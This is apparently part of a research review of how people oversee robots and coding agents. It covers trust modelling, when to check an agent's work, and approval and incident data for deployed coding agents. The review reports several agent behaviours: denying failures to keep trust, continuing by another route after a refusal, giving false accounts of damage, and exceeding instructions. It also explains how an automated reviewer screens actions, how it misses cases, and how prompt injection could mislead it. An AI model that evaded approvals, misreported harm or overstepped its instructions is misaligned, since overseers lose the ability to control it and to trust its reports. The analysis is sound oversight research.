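Later work shows that a robot could easily misuse a model of trust. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) found that people were more likely to let a delivery robot run autonomously when they trusted it more. After a failure, a long explanation was the best way to repair trust that was already low, but denial was the best way to prevent trust from falling. A robot that planned only to keep people's trust would therefore have a reason to deny its failures, which an overseer needs to know about to find faults. Planning for the team's payoff, as Chen and colleagues did, gives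 some protection because trusting a bad robot then lowers the robot's score, but only if the payoff includes the harm the robot causes.

### Robots that ask for help

The experiment closest to Tong's game is in *When To Seek Help* (2024). A robot collects objects and can either try alone or ask a human supervisor for help. The supervisor watches the robot, helps when it asks, and can intervene without being asked if she thinks it is about to fail. The researchers used one experiment to estimate how trust changes and a second to test a policy derived from the first. Teams performed better with this policy than with the best policy that ignored trust.

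The robot could also raise people's trust by asking for help with difficult objects. *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (2024) reports the same effect when supervisors also had to track a target. This is encouraging for designers who worry that an AI will look incompetent if it asks for too much help. The paper also reports that supervisors' trust fell when they interrupted the robot themselves.

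In the warehouse, though, an ask should make the operator trust this particular retrieval less, even if it makes her think better of the robot. If she takes it only as a sign that the robot is careful, she might approve the retrieval more confidently than before. The two experiments don't test for this confusion, because a supervisor who receives a request for help knows that she should step in.

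She can also see much of what the robot sees and step in uninvited. An experiment that ruled out both would show whether people can learn to treat it as a warning when the AI asks without explaining why, or whether they end up approving everything while the AI stops asking. Neither the trust experiments nor the belief experiments can tell these outcomes apart.

### Checking partway through a task

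People may also check badly because they check at the wrong time. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) studied agents that carry out long tasks on a computer, where one early mistake can spoil every later step. They first watched eight people supervise such agents. Seven disliked having to wait until the end to check the result. Participants missed an error in 5 of the 40 trials, sometimes because they expected the agent to correct itself later.

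Zhou and colleagues then built a planner that decides when to pause the agent for a check. If the last verified step is i, the expected time with the next check at step j is

check + P(no error) · rest + Σ P(first error at m) · (diagnose + correct + redo + rest)

where the sum covers every step m from i + 1 to j, and "rest" is the expected time for the remaining work. The planner starts at the end of the task and works backwards to find the quickest schedule. In one example, five steps succeed with probabilities of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%, and each check, diagnosis and repeated step takes one unit of time. Once step 1 is verified, the planner checks step 2, then step 3, and then waits until step 5. It checks most closely around the unreliable steps because a mistake there would affect everything that follows.

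The main test had 48 participants from a university community, who received $5 for about 15 minutes. Each completed seven trials with a simulated agent that took 8 to 16 steps to shop online, edit images or play a cooking game. They did each kind of task once with the planner's checks and once with a single check at the end. The remaining trial had no error. The planner's checks reduced the average time by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred them.

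Intermediate checks saved about 29% of the time when the agent erred early and about 2% when it erred in the middle, but added 4.5% when it erred late. The 36-second saving was measured in paired trials that all contained an error. At the accuracy assumed in the planner, about a third of runs would have no error, and extra checks save no time in those. If the saving in runs with errors stayed at 36 seconds, the average over all runs would be at most 24 seconds.

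The planner is forward-looking in the sense that it weighs a check now against repeated work later, so the result supports planning ahead about when to check. Because the system told participants when to look, the result doesn't show that they would choose such a schedule themselves. Their comments suggest they might not, since they expected easy tasks such as shopping to need fewer checks, but the simulated agent was least reliable per step at shopping.

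## Approval records from deployed AI agents

Developers who use coding agents already make the overseer's choice many times a day. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, runs commands and edits files on a developer's computer, and under its original settings it asks for permission each time. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex, and in August 2026 it made an automated reviewer the default on several plans.

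### What a 97% approval rate can hide

An excellent overseer could have the same approval rate as a careless one. Suppose three developers each see 1,000 prompts, of which 30 are harmful, and each rejects 30. (The figures are invented.)

| Developer | Harmful proposals rejected | Harmless proposals rejected | Harmful proposals that run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises every harmful proposal | 30 | 0 | 0 |
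| Rejects all 30 deletions, 10 of them harmful, and approves the rest | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Approves without reading, but declines when she has changed her mind about the task | About 1 | About 29 | About 29 |

The developer who rejects deletions is the closest to Tong's myopic overseer. She judges each kind of proposal by how often that kind is harmful, and nothing the agent knows about a particular deletion affects her answer.

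The rarer harmful proposals are, the less the approval rate shows about whether developers catch them. If only one proposal in 1,000 were harmful, a developer who caught every one would have an approval rate just 0.1 percentage points lower than a developer who caught none. Differences in how often people change their minds would easily hide that gap.

Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. A developer may reject a plan because she prefers another design, so this rate doesn't show that users would notice a dangerous command.

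The 97% figure also excludes actions that ran without a prompt. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a small study of permission systems, 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts.

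### Planting a dangerous command

An experimenter can avoid the problem by controlling which proposals are harmful. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which did nothing if approved. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured.

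Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. Anthropic's automated reviewer, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed 6 that testers had rejected.

This is good evidence that the testers were mostly not reading the requests, which is a different failure from the one Tong describes. The executive can't see the race condition however carefully she reads the request, whereas the testers could have seen the danger in the text. Teaching people what a request means won't help much if they don't read it.

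The testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Turan's fatigue model assumed a reviewer who starts out perfect and never falls below 20%, so even the fresh testers did worse than the model's most tired reviewer. The decline may not all be fatigue, because people who have seen fifty harmless prompts also have reason to expect the next one to be harmless. A study could separate the two explanations by giving people a break, which should restore their attention without changing what they have learned about the agent.

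All this evidence comes from Anthropic, which designed the comparison and published it when announcing the new default for its own product. Anthropic also claimed there that auto mode users at business customers ship about 25% more code changes. The testers had none of their own work at risk, so developers working on a real database might be more careful.

Anthropic's second comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. If users keep manual approval for their riskiest work, those sessions will contain more harm even if manual review works just as well. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

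### What the automated reviewer knows

Auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. Enterprise customers initially had to opt in. In an October update, Anthropic said it would extend the default to most Claude apps for Pro, Max and Team users.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how auto mode screens an agent's actions. Low-risk actions, such as reading files or editing them within the project, go ahead immediately. A separate language model checks all other actions against the user's requests and a list of dangerous kinds of action. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer alternative or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to step in.

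In an earlier test, this reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude Code had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. In terms of Tong's game, the reviewer could tell that the proposal was harmful but not whether this particular human would object to it.

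Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue for keeping people involved because a user's intentions originate with the user, and her instructions are often too vague for a model to fill in the rest. They found that 15 of 21 production agent systems asked for approval while the agent was running. But they describe users as "OK-button machines", because a single task can trigger dozens of approval prompts.

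Anthropic's results are consistent with this. They suggest that auto mode is better than a typical user who clicks through prompts, but Anthropic concedes that it is "arguably a regression" for somebody who reviews every action carefully. A sensible division of labor would have the model look for danger and ask the human only when her wishes are unclear.

### Lapsed oversight or a different kind?

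Long before the default changed, experienced users were already approving fewer individual steps. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

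Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening when something goes wrong. The Decoder, a technology news site, was more skeptical, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

The shift to automatic approval could explain the whole rise in interruptions, even if no user became more watchful. Suppose that users interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each step and 21% when they don't. Doubling the share of automatic approval from 20% to 40% would then raise interruptions from 5% to 9%. (These two rates are chosen to fit the rise, and the calculation assumes that turns divide between the modes as sessions do.) Anthropic also notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more input, and that new users start with manual approval because it was the default.

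Users most often interrupted an agent to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because it was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). Stopping a dangerous action isn't among the five common reasons that Anthropic lists. Most of these users seem to be steering the work, which is useful but won't necessarily protect them from a harmful command.

Watching also works only if there is time to react. A developer can interrupt an agent that is rewriting the wrong module, but probably not one that is deleting a folder. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of actions through its API were irreversible, so watching is adequate for most work, but not for the irreversible actions, where mistakes matter most.

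A developer can even reasonably drop the approval prompts altogether. Suppose each prompt takes five seconds to review, one in 1,000 is dangerous, and she catches 13.6% of those, as the testers did. Reviewing then saves time only if a dangerous command would delay her by more than about ten hours. If she caught them all, the break-even point would be about 83 minutes. A developer who knows she reviews badly therefore has less reason to review and more reason to keep backups or restrict the agent's access.

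### Do developers add other safeguards?

Independent surveys offer some evidence on whether people replace approval with something else. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, which supports Anthropic's interpretation. But 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review, and only 20% logged or audited what their agents did.

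Wu and colleagues tested 77 combinations of activity and action type. In 48 of them, developers who gave agents more autonomy in the activity tended to approve actions with less scrutiny. The researchers looked for signs that these developers compensated with other safeguards and found none.

Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were not significantly more careful about its actions. Of these developers, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. This matters because an action such as reading a password file may leave no trace in the code. However, developers who inspected the line-by-line changes were more careful about approving several sensitive types of action, including privileged or destructive commands.

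Among developers who knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how long and how often people had used agents. Awareness probably doesn't make people careless, and other differences between the groups could explain the gap. Still, these answers give little reason to expect that warning developers about incidents will fix their reviewing.

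For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, a third skimmed them, and a fifth approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These are self-reports, and people who volunteer for a survey about permissions may care about them more than most.

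About three-quarters of the same respondents did say they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. Focusing on certain types of action is sensible, but reviewers who do so would miss a request that looks routine and has a hidden fault, such as the authentication rewrite.

Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as evidence of a stable preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline. An agent that learned from such approvals could make the same mistake as the warehouse robot that stops warning an operator who clicked "approve" without reading.

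The effect of a refusal can be unclear too. After one interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it stopped asking and continued by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route still respected the limits they had set. In Tong's game, by contrast, a refusal ends the proposal for that round.

### What incident reports add

Approval records rarely include what happened afterwards, whereas incident reports start with the damage. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, published between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, and the rest described demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. User review was a factor in 105 reports. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative,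 and a few involved both.

Even a careful reader can't judge a command if the approval prompt doesn't show what it will do. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. Paying more attention would have helped the testers who approved an obviously dangerous command, but here the developer would need to see what the command will do to her files, or be able to undo it afterwards. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user has reviewed them.

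The reports are not enough to measure how risky automatic approval is. Automatic approval was a factor in 28% of them, but between 20% and over 40% of Claude Code sessions used it, depending on the user's experience. On those figures alone, it might make no difference to the risk of an incident. The comparison is very rough, because the reports cover 13 products and people report only some of their accidents. Measuring the risk would require the number of incidents per session with and without automatic approval, on similar tasks.

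The reports give some indication of how often agents know that something is wrong. Where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases, acknowledged the harm and apologised in 21%, and gave a false account in 11%. An agent that doesn't recognise damage after causing it probably didn't foresee it either. If so, many of these accidents fall outside Tong's model, where the AI knows about the harm in advance.

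### Prompts that come from rules

The high approval rate is also weak evidence of myopia about information, because most prompts don't come from the agent's own judgment. Zhong and colleagues describe six major coding agents whose prompts depend on fixed file policies and filters that match command text. Like the mandatory approvals in the warehouse example, these prompts aren't credible asks, so a developer is right to infer nothing from them.

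Claude Code sometimes stops on its own. It asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, so its questions are at least somewhat selective. But the most common reason for its stops, by Anthropic's classification, was to offer a choice between approaches (35%), and only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before an action. Those requests are the closest match to Tong's asks in the published data. Comparing users' answers to them with their answers to automatic prompts for similar actions would directly test whether people notice the difference between the two.

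Auto mode may make an agent's warnings harder to use. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages and the results of its commands before the reviewing model sees the record, so that the agent can't talk it into approving something and hidden instructions in a file can't mislead it. This is a sensible precaution against an agent with interests of its own, but it also means the reviewer wouldn't see a warning if the agent found a race condition and mentioned it while proceeding. One compromise might be to pass on warnings but not reassurances, since an agent trying to get a bad action approved has little reason to call it dangerous.

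### Data that would separate the explanations

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) comes closer to the right kind of data because its simulated agent starts actions that go beyond the user's request, so the researchers know which approvals are mistakes. Salerno and colleagues report that the 113 participants explicitly approved most of the overreach. Letting users write their own rules in advance blocked less overreach than asking about each action or using an automated reviewer.

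Researchers could test for myopia about information by planting harmful proposals whose danger the user can't see and having the agent attach a warning to a random half. Users who understand the warnings should approve far fewer of the proposals that carry one. Users who ignore the warnings or never read the screen should approve both halves equally often. To tell these last two groups apart, the study should also plant a few obviously dangerous commands, as Anthropic did. Users who catch those but ignore the warnings are reading the proposals but overlooking the agent's information.

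The study would also need to put warnings on some harmless proposals, because if all the warnings were accurate, a person who rejected every proposal with a warning would look perfect. Repeating the test over several weeks would show whether people learn which warnings to trust.

Researchers could use real records to answer the same question on a larger scale, but only if independent reviewers graded a random sample of proposals without knowing the users' decisions. Otherwise the harmful proposals that users rejected would mostly go uncounted, because they never ran. If one proposal in 1,000 were harmful, the reviewers would have to grade about 100,000 to find 100. Only the vendors hold records on that scale. Anthropic acknowledges that laboratories often choose the questions for the analyses they publish, and it has run a pilot in which three outside institutions designed their own studies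 of Claude usage data. The same arrangement would suit a study of approvals that recorded the agent's own warnings separately from automatic prompts.
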